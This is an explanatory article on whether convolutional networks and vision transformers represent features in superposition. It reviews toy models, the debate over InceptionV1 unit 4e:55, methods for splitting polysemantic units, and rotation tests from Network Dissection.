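# Evidence of superposition in convolutional and vision transformer models

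## What superposition means in an image model, and what would show it

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. It matters most to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. If every unit stood for one property, a researcher could understand a layer by studying its units one at a time. Under superposition this would fail, because each property would be spread across several units that also represent other properties.

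Much of the early support for superposition came from image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the term to describe InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They had found single units in it that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as unit 4e:55, which seemed to respond to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that these networks represent more features than they have dimensions. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

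### Channels, tokens and the residual stream

A convolutional layer runs a set of learned filters over an image or the previous layer's output. A channel is one filter together with its responses at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channels. The network computes a channel's value at one position by taking a weighted sum over all the previous layer's channels within a small window, adding a bias, and applying a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

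At each position, the layer holds a vector with one entry per channel. A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid outputs about 100,000 numbers per image, but it applies the same 512 detectors at every position, so it has 512 dimensions to represent what is present at any one position. Superposition in such a layer would therefore mean representing more than 512 features, not more than 100,000.

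The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) doesn't use convolution. It cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, and maps each list through a learned linear projection to a vector of fixed width, called a patch token. A 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch token. An extra vector in the sequence, the class token, gathers information about the whole image, and the classifier uses only its final state. In each layer, self-attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (a small two-layer network) processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it.

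In ViT-Base, the smallest model in that paper, the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each MLP block expands it to 3,072 hidden neurons, applies a GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU that lets small negative values through), and projects the result back down to 768. Across 12 layers, 36,864 hidden neurons write into the same 768 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. This does not prove superposition, since many neurons may contribute to one feature, but it makes the residual stream an obvious place to look for it.

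A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer or one hidden neuron of an MLP block. Residual-stream coordinates do not count as units because the residual stream has, in theory, no privileged basis, that is, no coordinate system that the architecture singles out. Convolutional channels do have a privileged basis because a ReLU acts on each channel separately, so rotating the vector before the ReLU changes the function the layer computes. The hidden neurons of an MLP block have one for the same reason. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the reverse rotation into those maps, and have essentially the same model with entirely different coordinates. We should therefore expect a single residual coordinate to look like a jumble.

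In practice, the residual axes do not seem to be entirely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a language model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They ruled out layer normalization and numerical precision as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update separately. A follow-up on a much smaller language model, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, found that the effect disappeared under plain gradient descent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained with Adam, so the same partial alignment may well exist in vision transformers, though neither experiment tested one.

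### Features as overlapping directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not a single unit carries it. "Contains a curve" and "contains a floppy ear" are possible features. The term is hard to define strictly. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred to call a feature a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

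The hypothesis assumes that features correspond to directions. A direction is a vector in a layer's activation space, that is, a weighted combination of its dimensions; a single unit is the special case with all the weight on one of them. If feature i has direction dᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's activation vector is

x = Σ aᵢdᵢ

The simplest way to read feature i back is to take the dot product of x with dᵢ. This gives aᵢ, plus aⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) for every other active feature j. The added terms are interference, a false signal that other features contribute to the readout of feature i. Their size depends on dᵢ · dⱼ. When two directions are at right angles, this dot product is zero and the features don't interfere.

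A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), quotes the Welch bound, a classical lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.03, so having four times as many features as dimensions need not cause much interference between any two of them.

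Small cases show the mechanism better. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of the three unit feature vectors have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving 1, 0, 0, so the network recovers this input without error even though it stores three features in two dimensions. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the third reads −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network still identifies the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no method could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

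How much interference between features in superposition matters depends on how often they are present together. If three features are each present independently on 1 percent of inputs, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. At 30 percent, they coincide on more than a fifth of inputs, and the arrangement works poorly. Superposition therefore relies on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time.

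The triangle cannot occur unchanged in the outputs of a convolutional layer after a ReLU, because its directions have negative coordinates and those outputs are never negative. If each feature, appearing alone, raises some set of channels from zero, its direction has no negative entries. The dot product of two such directions is positive if they share a channel and zero otherwise. Interference is then positive and looks like a weak detection, so a ReLU on the readout does not remove it.

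If each feature raises two of four channels equally, six features fit, one for each pair of channels. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own readout is 1, the four features that share a channel with it read 0.5, and the one that uses the other two channels reads 0. A bias of -0.5, followed by a ReLU and a doubling, keeps the active feature at 1 and sets the rest to 0. Negative weights from the channels a feature does not use can also remove the false readings. However, the bias removes any feature active at less than half strength. Features that are active together also cause worse errors than in the triangle, because two features with no channel in common make all four channels equally high, and all six features then read as present.

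This case can arise through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model on ten features, with a ReLU on its hidden layer of five neurons. When each feature was present in no more than about 4 percent of inputs, every feature came to correspond to a pair of neurons. The residual stream of a vision transformer can hold both positive and negative values, so features there can still be packed in the way that causes less error, with negative overlaps that a ReLU removes.

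### Mixed units without superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so some units must be polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic units without superposition, and treating "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms causes a good deal of confusion.

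A rotated basis can produce mixed units. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane and everything is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers one feature per unit. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the units. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. This exact rotation is impossible after a ReLU because it needs negative values, but two features can still share a channel in a layer with dimensions to spare. As long as the feature directions are linearly independent, the next layer's weights can cancel the overlap completely, and the layer with the shared channel has not represented more features than it has dimensions.

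A unit may also track one property that the observer fails to recognize. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of units in InceptionV1 that detect fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that people have no good word for some familiar visual patterns, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. Someone who sorts the images that activate a unit most by object name could easily mistake a detector for such a pattern for a polysemantic unit. Similarly, a neuron in a language model that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to one word with several senses. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), work on mixed neurons had not checked whether the inputs that trigger them share a word form.

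Mixed units can also arise by chance in training, even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed this with theory and toy experiments in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and called it incidental polysemanticity. Weights start out random, so for each feature, some unit happens to correlate with it slightly better than the others do. Training amplifies that difference, and a penalty on activations drives the other units to zero for that feature until only one still represents it. If the same unit starts out correlating best with both dogs and airplanes, it can end up representing both.

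The preliminary write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often two features will share a unit by chance. With n features and m units, any two features have the same leading unit with probability 1/m, which gives about n²/2m collisions. For 256 features and 1,024 units, that is around 32. Roughly half of these collisions last, because the two features push the unit in opposite directions and a later ReLU can tell them apart. Adding units reduces collisions slowly, and they become rare only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features.

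It is an open question how much of this happens in real image models. The activation penalty is not common in practice, and the toy network saw only one feature at a time in training. A commenter on the write-up predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to nothing, once features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should measure it. Convolutional layers present another obstacle because a channel has no negative values after a ReLU, so it cannot use them to represent the second feature. Something else would have to separate the two features, such as the context in which each appears. The write-up mentions this possibility but does not test it.

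### What the toy models predict

The basic toy network of Elhage and colleagues is trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and rebuild the list through a ReLU. They vary how rare the features are and how heavily they weight errors on each one, which they call its importance. With five features and two dimensions, if the features are almost always present, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the other three. If each is absent 80 percent of the time, it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

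Rare features share dimensions, while common and important ones get their own. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a trade-off over a limited number of dimensions, and its toy model differs somewhat from the first one but gives the same main qualitative results. The change between having a dedicated dimension and sharing one is sharp, but a single layer can contain both kinds of feature. In the version with ten features and five hidden neurons, at some levels of sparsity the three most important features have a neuron each and the next three share two neurons. A layer with many clean units, or with only a few mixed ones, may therefore still have features in superposition.

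Many visual features are rare. Most positions in most images contain no curve and no dog head. If the superposition hypothesis is taken literally, edges and other common patterns in an image classifier should get their own channels, while parts of rarely seen objects should share channels. But a feature's importance to the task also matters. Floppy ears are rare across photographs in general, but they may well get a dedicated channel in a network trained on ImageNet, the standard training set, because the network has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog.

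### What would count as evidence

Evidence of superposition in a trained network has to be indirect because the features and their directions are unknown, whereas in a toy model the researcher chooses the features and can look up their directions. Five observations would count as evidence, and they differ a lot in strength.

1. Units with unrelated triggers. These are the easiest to find and the weakest evidence, given how many other things produce them. The judgement that the triggers are unrelated also rests on a person looking at pictures.

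2. Features that are readable only from combinations of units. This shows that features do not line up with units, though a rotated basis would show it too. A failed linear readout, on the other hand, does not prove a feature absent. Shi and colleagues work through two features that share one dimension in opposite directions. When each is present 1 percent of the time, a ReLU readout recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each, and the best linear readout is stuck at 50 percent.

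3. More usable directions than dimensions. This is the definition itself, and no orthogonal code can imitate it. The difficulty is in "usable". A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a large learned dictionary, returns as many directions as its designer asked for, whatever the network under study contains. Each direction has to carry a value that a decoder can recover, and the network has to make some use of it.

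4. Measurable interference. Activating one feature should produce a false signal in the readout of an unrelated one, of about the size that their dot product predicts. "Unrelated" is essential here. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish overlap that saves space from overlap that reflects real structure in the data, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week. Detectors for curves at neighbouring angles may overlap simply because the curves look alike.

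5. Later layers that read the combinations. If a feature lies across ten channels, some unit in the next layer should have weights that pick out that pattern, along with a bias or inhibitory weights that suppress the interference. Removing the pattern should then change the output in the way the feature's supposed role implies. This is the hardest of the five to obtain, and the only one that bears directly on whether the network itself uses the packed features or whether an outside decoder has merely managed to extract them.

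## Single units that respond to unrelated things

Researchers usually find mixed units by running many photographs through a network and collecting the ones that activate each unit most strongly, often cropped to the region that activated it. If these top images fall into groups with nothing apparent in common, such as shaggy dogs and mazes, the unit looks polysemantic. Researchers often cross-check with feature visualization, which optimizes an image to strongly activate the unit.

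The images that activate a unit most strongly show only the extreme end of its responses. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit in a convolutional network whose top nine images were all human faces, but which also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Few people would call that unit polysemantic, but anyone who looked only at the top nine images would have mislabeled it as a human face detector.

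Feature visualization can give an even narrower view. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) pointed out in *Feature Visualization* that optimization generally produces just one extreme example, whereas a dataset lets a researcher see examples across the full range of activations. A dog detector should respond both to close-ups of faces and to whole dogs in profile, but a single generated image may show only one of these.

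Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had tackled this problem in 2016. They searched the dataset for varied examples and started a separate optimization from each kind. For a unit that recognizes bell peppers, this produced separate images for facets such as several red peppers together or green peppers on the plant. The 2017 article proposed something simpler, a diversity term. The researcher generates several images at once and rewards them for differing from each other. In outline, the optimizer maximizes

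Σ a(xᵢ) − λ Σ s(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where a(xᵢ) is the unit's activation on image i, s measures how similar two of the images are, and λ sets how much their similarity counts against them. If λ is too small, the images may all come out the same. If it is too large, the optimizer trades activation for variety, and the images start to differ in ways that have nothing to do with the unit.

The diversity term can make a unit look simpler or more mixed. Seminar slides by Vogt reproduce two of the article's examples from InceptionV1. In layer 4a, ordinary optimization suggested that unit 143 detects the top of a dog's head, with curved fur and eyes, but the diverse images showed that brown fur texture alone is enough to activate it. In layer 4e, the diverse images for unit 55 showed cats, foxes and cars.

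### Unit 4e:55

This second unit became the best-known polysemantic unit in any image model. In 2020, Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that its triggers (cat faces, cat legs and car fronts) had some property in common, because feature visualization seemed to show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. Their view became the standard account. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article by AISafety.info, says that, as far as anyone can tell, the unit does not respond to something that cats and cars share, and that it "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

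Cat faces and car fronts rarely occupy the same patch of a photograph, so they could share a channel with little interference. This makes superposition a plausible explanation for a unit that responds to both, but the explanation assumes that the triggers are unrelated and that they share a unit because there are too few channels.

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects both. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the canonical vision examples of superposition were errors, including the circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across dog units, which the next section covers. *推翻一切！* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives the details for 4e:55. Cammarata reads the unit as a V-shape detector. It responds positively to the pointed face of a fox, shooting flames,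 the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. The images that push it furthest below zero contain round things such as balls, wheels and round faces.

Cammarata attributes the original mistake to the optimizer that generates the images. It maximizes the unit's activation, and because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, it adds whiskers and fur that raise the activation slightly but are not what the unit is for. People then name the unit after the whiskers. According to Gao, Cammarata's team tuned the optimizer's constraints so that the generated images followed the way real photographs activate the unit, and examined both poles together.

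Such a mistake would not be unusual. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions unit 372, which correlates best with cats but appears to detect whiskers pointing left. If 4e:55 detects a V shape, cats and cars share the unit because both contain that shape, not because the network had too few units to represent them separately.

### Does the V explain the whole unit?

The best argument for the V is that it accounts for images that the old description, "cat faces and car fronts," did not, such as a fireboat. The foxes also support it slightly, since they appeared among the diverse images in 2017, long before anyone proposed the V.

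A V shape explains some of the unit's responses less well than others. The 2020 list included cat legs, which do not obviously form a V. A cat's face is also fairly round, which should count against the explanation unless the unit responds to the muzzle or the ears and ignores the outline. V shapes are also so common in photographs that a person told to look for one will find it in many images that do not activate the unit.

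These doubts can be tested, because a V is easy to draw. *Curve Detectors* closely examines curve-detecting units because the field disagreed about whether units track properties of images that people can put into words. One could study 4e:55 in the same way by showing it plain Vs with no fur or chrome, changing their angle, turning them upside down, and measuring the response. One could also keep the fur and headlights but blunt the V. Gao's account covers which pictures excite and inhibit the unit, but not how strongly it responds to a plain V, so this interpretation, like the old one, rests mostly on people looking at pictures.

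A description that fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly may fail for images that activate it moderately. In work for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), a study of an image model called CLIP, Cammarata discovered that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activation. Cammarata also concedes, in discussing language models, that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how weak an activation one counts.

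A method from the 2021 study could test whether 4e:55 responds to V shapes. For several neurons, including one for Donald Trump, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images and plotted how likely each kind of image was at each activation level. If 4e:55 responds to Vs, its weaker activations should come from blunter or partly hidden Vs, whatever the object. If its mid-range activations came from cat faces and car fronts of every shape, the V would describe only the strongest activations, and the unit would still be mixed.

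### What a negative pole can show

Half of the V reading concerns the negative pole, and InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to its channels. Ignoring the bias, we can write the sum of a unit's weighted inputs, before the ReLU, as excitation minus inhibition:

h = E⁺ − E⁻

A ball gives a large negative h and a blank wall gives an h near zero, but after the ReLU both are zero, so later layers cannot use this unit to detect round objects. In this network, the unit therefore cannot represent a second feature with its negative pole.

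Negative weights still have a function, which Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* should be studied using images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. In these images, inhibition keeps the unit from firing when it shouldn't. Another prediction for 4e:55 is therefore that a V with something round beside or inside it should activate the unit less than the same V alone. If it does, the round shapes help define what counts as a V.

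A unit this deep may not have an opposite that people can recognise. Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 48 people, using 15 features from each of three InceptionV1 layers (the first, 4a and 5a). Each trial showed six images that strongly excite a feature, then asked the participant to pick from nine new images the one that excites it most and the one that inhibits it most. People could find the exciting image in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer, where it often looks like the exciting image with its colours reversed, than in 4a and 5a. Layer 4e lies between 4a and 5a.

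That makes a clear opposition between V shapes and round shapes somewhat surprising, but does not rule it out. The features in the experiment were directions found by clustering activations, not single units. Geometry may also be a special case, since the images that most inhibit a curve detector in layer 3b contain curves of the opposite orientation. If 4e:55 is a shape detector among object detectors, we would expect roughly this, with round shapes at its negative pole.

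Networks can also use negative weights to cancel interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. With twelve hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, each input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects roughly cancelled. So the negative weights behind those balls and wheels could also be suppressing a false signal.

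Hamblin and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in InceptionV1. For 20 random units in each layer, they collected the images that produced the most total excitation and inhibition, regardless of the final activation. In deeper layers, different units often shared the same top images. Some images were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units, and these typically showed one salient thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had put those features in superposition. The result is consistent with that, but an image that activates the previous layer unusually strongly would also rank high for every unit, because the inputs to every unit would be larger.

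### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

One can examine how each of a unit's top images activates it, rather than debate what the images have in common. Suppose a unit has four input channels, all with weight 1. An image of a cauliflower produces inputs of 3, 2, 0 and 0, and an image of a clock produces 0, 0, 2 and 3. Both give the unit an activation of 5, but through different channels. Several methods use such differences to separate the things that activate a unit.

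An earlier method, by O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), is described in *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024). It takes the images that activate a unit most and clusters them by the activations of the whole layer, rather than by the unit's inputs. Each cluster gives a concept vector, a direction that combines many units. A unit that responds to peacocks and vans, for example, yields one direction for each. But the layer's activations depend on everything in the picture. *PURE* gives the example of a unit for vegetation on the horizon, whose images are separated by this clustering because some happen to contain airplanes or boats.

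PURE clusters the contributions instead. For unit k and each channel i in the layer below, it computes

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

that is, the channel's activation times the effect of a small change in it on the unit. Each image now has a list of contributions, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts these lists into a chosen number of clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron. To classify a new image, one computes its contributions and finds the nearest cluster. The network itself doesn't change.

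Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the layer before the classifier in three ResNets, convolutional networks of 34, 50 and 101 layers, using the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly. One unit's images separated into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and boars. Other units split into more closely related groups, and some, such as a unit for coral structure, were already fairly monosemantic. To score the splits, they cropped the images and used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure whether the crops were close together within each cluster and far apart between clusters. PURE's clusters scored better than clusters based on layer activations, and nearly as well as clusters made directly from the cropped images by DINOv2, a strong vision model.

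K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, so getting two clusters from a unit's crops does not show that the unit has two meanings. The CLIP distances help with this, but they measure how similar two crops are in another network's representation. A V shape in fur and a V shape in water might be far apart by that measure, even if the unit responds to the V in both.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a threshold for calling a channel polysemantic and then rewired the network. They first looked for channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 that were relevant to two classes. A channel counted as relevant to a class if it supplied more than 3 percent of the total contribution to that class's score on at least 75 percent of the class's training images. They then averaged the contributions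 from the layer below for each class, and called the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages was under 0.5. Channel 1660, for example, is relevant to digital clocks and cauliflower, with a similarity of 0.47.

To split such a channel, the method makes two copies, one for each class, and removes from each the inputs that mainly serve the other class. Both copies keep the inputs that serve neither class in particular, so a third channel carries only those inputs and subtracts them so that they don't count twice. The network's output stays the same. Across all the channels that met the definition, the copy meant for a class reached 114 or 125 percent of the original activation on validation images of that class, while the other copy was at −9 or −21 percent. The third channel was close to zero.

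Part of this success is built into the method, which cuts connections according to which class they serve and picks the cut-off that best separates the two. The near-zero third channel is more informative. It suggests that very little of channel 1660's response to clocks and cauliflower comes through inputs that serve both equally. This is less surprising given that the researchers had selected channels with dissimilar inputs, but it still counts against the idea that clocks and cauliflower share a simple property that the previous layer had already detected.

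The same procedure would be a good test of 4e:55. If cats and cars reached the unit through the same channels for slanted edges, a split would fail, which would strongly support the V reading. A successful split would be less conclusive, because a network can detect one property by several routes. For example, a dog-head detector might receive left-facing heads from one group of channels and right-facing heads from another. These methods would split it, though few people would call it polysemantic. Similarly, 4e:55 could detect V shapes through one group of channels for fur edges and another for metal edges.

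A clean split shows that a unit has several input routes, but it does not show superposition. Hesse and colleagues list two possible causes of mixing, superposition and features that do not line up with the channels, and their method does not distinguish between them. Their layer has 2,048 channels and feeds a classifier with 1,000 classes, so the network had enough channels to tell the classes apart without combining clocks and cauliflower in one unit. It may still have too few channels if it needs many features per class, but a chance pairing early in training seems just as plausible.

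Looking at how later layers use channel 1660 would help more. For the network's purposes, the channel carries two features if later layers combine it with other channels to tell clocks from cauliflower, and one if they respond to both in the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons in language models both by what makes them fire and by what they add to the output. The image studies here examine only what makes units fire.

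### Splitting dimensions in a vision transformer

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) extends exact splitting to vision transformers and removes the need for class labels. For each of the patch tokens that activate a unit most, the method multiplies each input to the unit by its weight, which gives a list of contributions. A clustering algorithm then groups these lists, determining the number of groups automatically and leaving out doubtful cases. Each group becomes a subunit. If an input clearly matters more to some groups than to others, its weight goes to those groups; otherwise all the subunits share it equally. Since the divided weights always add up to the original ones, the subunits' activations add up exactly to the original unit's.

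DUNE was tested on the final layer of a DINOv2 model, with about eight times as many subunits as original dimensions. The coherence score for the images that most activate each unit rose from 36 to 65. A second score, which measures how well a single-concept description predicts a unit's activation across the whole test set, rose from 10 to 34. The sparse autoencoder with the highest coherence scored 57 and 32, and it lowered classification accuracy from 84.3 to 82.9 percent, while DUNE necessarily left accuracy unchanged.

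These numbers may be weaker evidence of mixing in a transformer than they appear. The layer takes 3,072 inputs and has 768 outputs, which matches the step in an MLP block that writes back to the residual stream. If so, the "units" are residual-stream coordinates, which should respond to unrelated things with or without superposition, and the result would provide little evidence about the 3,072 hidden neurons.

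Bağcı and colleagues split each dimension independently, and they note that subunits of different dimensions may encode the same concept. A feature that runs through fifty coordinates can appear in fifty subunits, so the eightfold expansion does not mean that the layer represents eight times as many features as it has dimensions. The subunits are still useful. In an image-captioning model, suppressing the subunits linked to a target such as cake removed it from the caption, and at several levels of removal this preserved more of the rest of the caption than suppressing the original dimensions did.

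### One concept in photographs, drawings and text

Some units respond to things that look nothing alike but are clearly related. Goh and colleagues found many such units in CLIP. One, near the end of a convolutional version, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume and to spiders. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes these units as responding to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name. The article compares the Spider-Man unit with unit 483 of InceptionV1, which detects people in general and responds to faces.

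Spider-Man's red mask and his written name have almost no pixels in common, and they probably reach the unit through different channels. PURE could well split such a unit into two coherent parts, one for pictures and one for lettering. Calling the unit polysemantic would still be a mistake, because a single concept explains its triggers. Unlike training on object labels alone, CLIP's training also encourages this grouping, since photographs of Spider-Man and pictures of his name tend to come with similar captions.

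Spiders are a slightly different case because they share a word and an emblem with Spider-Man but are not the same subject. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity is of this kind and calls it recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one thing, extends to related things, and then extends to things related to those. Gao relays the example of a unit that begins with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli, which would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli.

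Many units could plausibly have grown by offshoots, but a believable chain between two triggers is weak evidence by itself, because nearly any two things can be connected with enough steps. A better test is to track the unit's responses during training. If it grew by offshoots, the intermediate triggers should appear before the distant ones. If two features landed on one unit by chance or for lack of space, there is no reason to expect intermediate triggers at all. Channel 1660 would be a good unit to test because it responds to both cauliflowers and digital clocks, and it is hard to think of an intermediate step between them.

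## Features spread across many channels

Superposition would also mean that some features are represented by combinations of channels, so we can ask how many channels it takes to represent one feature. Two well-known early studies seem to disagree about whether single channels are special.

### Random directions and rotated layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. For each unit i, they found the held-out images x with the largest values of φ(x) · eᵢ, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and eᵢ is the unit's axis. They then repeated the search with a random vector v in place of eᵢ.

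In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. For example, one MNIST unit responded most strongly to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was "no distinction" between units and random combinations of units, and that the space as a whole carried the meaning.

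Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the looking with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes, mostly down to the pixel. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent across the whole dataset. They then compared the marked area with the area labeled as each concept:

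IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A channel counted as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union with that concept was above 0.04. A channel that passed for several concepts counted only for the concept it matched best. A layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well each of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer detected labeled visual concepts, using a version of the network trained to classify scenes. The researchers then multiplied every activation vector by a random rotation matrix Q and scored the 256 new coordinates in the same way. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 percent fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network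 Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene classifier and an ImageNet classifier, and the number of concepts with detectors dropped in both.

The rotation cannot reduce accuracy by itself, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues checked that the later layers can learn to do this in training. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier, then reset and retrained the later layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.9 percent without a rotation, and to 51.7 percent with one.

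The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. The top images for almost any direction tend to look alike. If two images have similar activation vectors, they have similar dot products with any direction v, so if one dog picture ranks near the top, other dog pictures are likely to rank there too. Coherent top images are therefore good evidence that the layer places similar images close together, but weak evidence about the direction itself. Szegedy and colleagues conceded that their analysis did not explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

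IoU, measured over the whole dataset, penalizes a channel both for firing strongly in the wrong places and for missing the concept elsewhere. In a rotated layer, Zhou and colleagues found that the best direction for heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit.

But a threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a channel marks 0.5 percent of all pixels and a concept covers 1 percent. The channel passes if about 12 percent of the area it marks belongs to the concept, even if the other 88 percent is unrelated. So the rotation test shows that channels match nameable concepts much better than random directions do, but not that most channels are monosemantic.

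A drop in the number of detectors after a random rotation does not count against superposition either. In the earlier example of a four-channel layer that represents six features, each as a pair of channels, every channel responds to three features. After a random rotation, each coordinate would respond to a mixture of all six, so the number of detectors would probably fall in that layer too. The test also does not examine deliberately chosen directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), for instance, used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features that were not apparent from single units.

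### How many channels one concept needs

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) looked for "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that respond only to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. By their standard, a grandmother cell for cats would have to fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else, so it would not be enough for the ten images that activated it most to all show cats.

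One study tested the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer on pictures of objects from 20 classes, keeping only each channel's highest response to each picture. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a channel that came close to being a dedicated detector for that class.

They then measured how many channels a classifier needs. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 channels and ranked the channels by the size of their weights. They retrained it on the top one, two, three, five, ten and so on, and compared each result with the full set's performance.

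| Class | Channels for 50% of full performance | Channels for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The median class needed 10 channels to reach half of full performance and 40 to reach 90 percent. Smaller sets might have done as well, because ranking by weight does not necessarily find the best combination. But even for people, the class that came closest to having its own channel, one channel was far from enough. Which channels are active also seems to carry more of the information than how strongly they respond. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive response in this layer with a 1, average precision in image classification fell only from 65.6 to 60.8 percent.

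Researchers continued to disagree about how to describe such results. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) cites some who reported grandmother cells, some who preferred the weaker term "object detectors", and some who thought the representation was mostly distributed.

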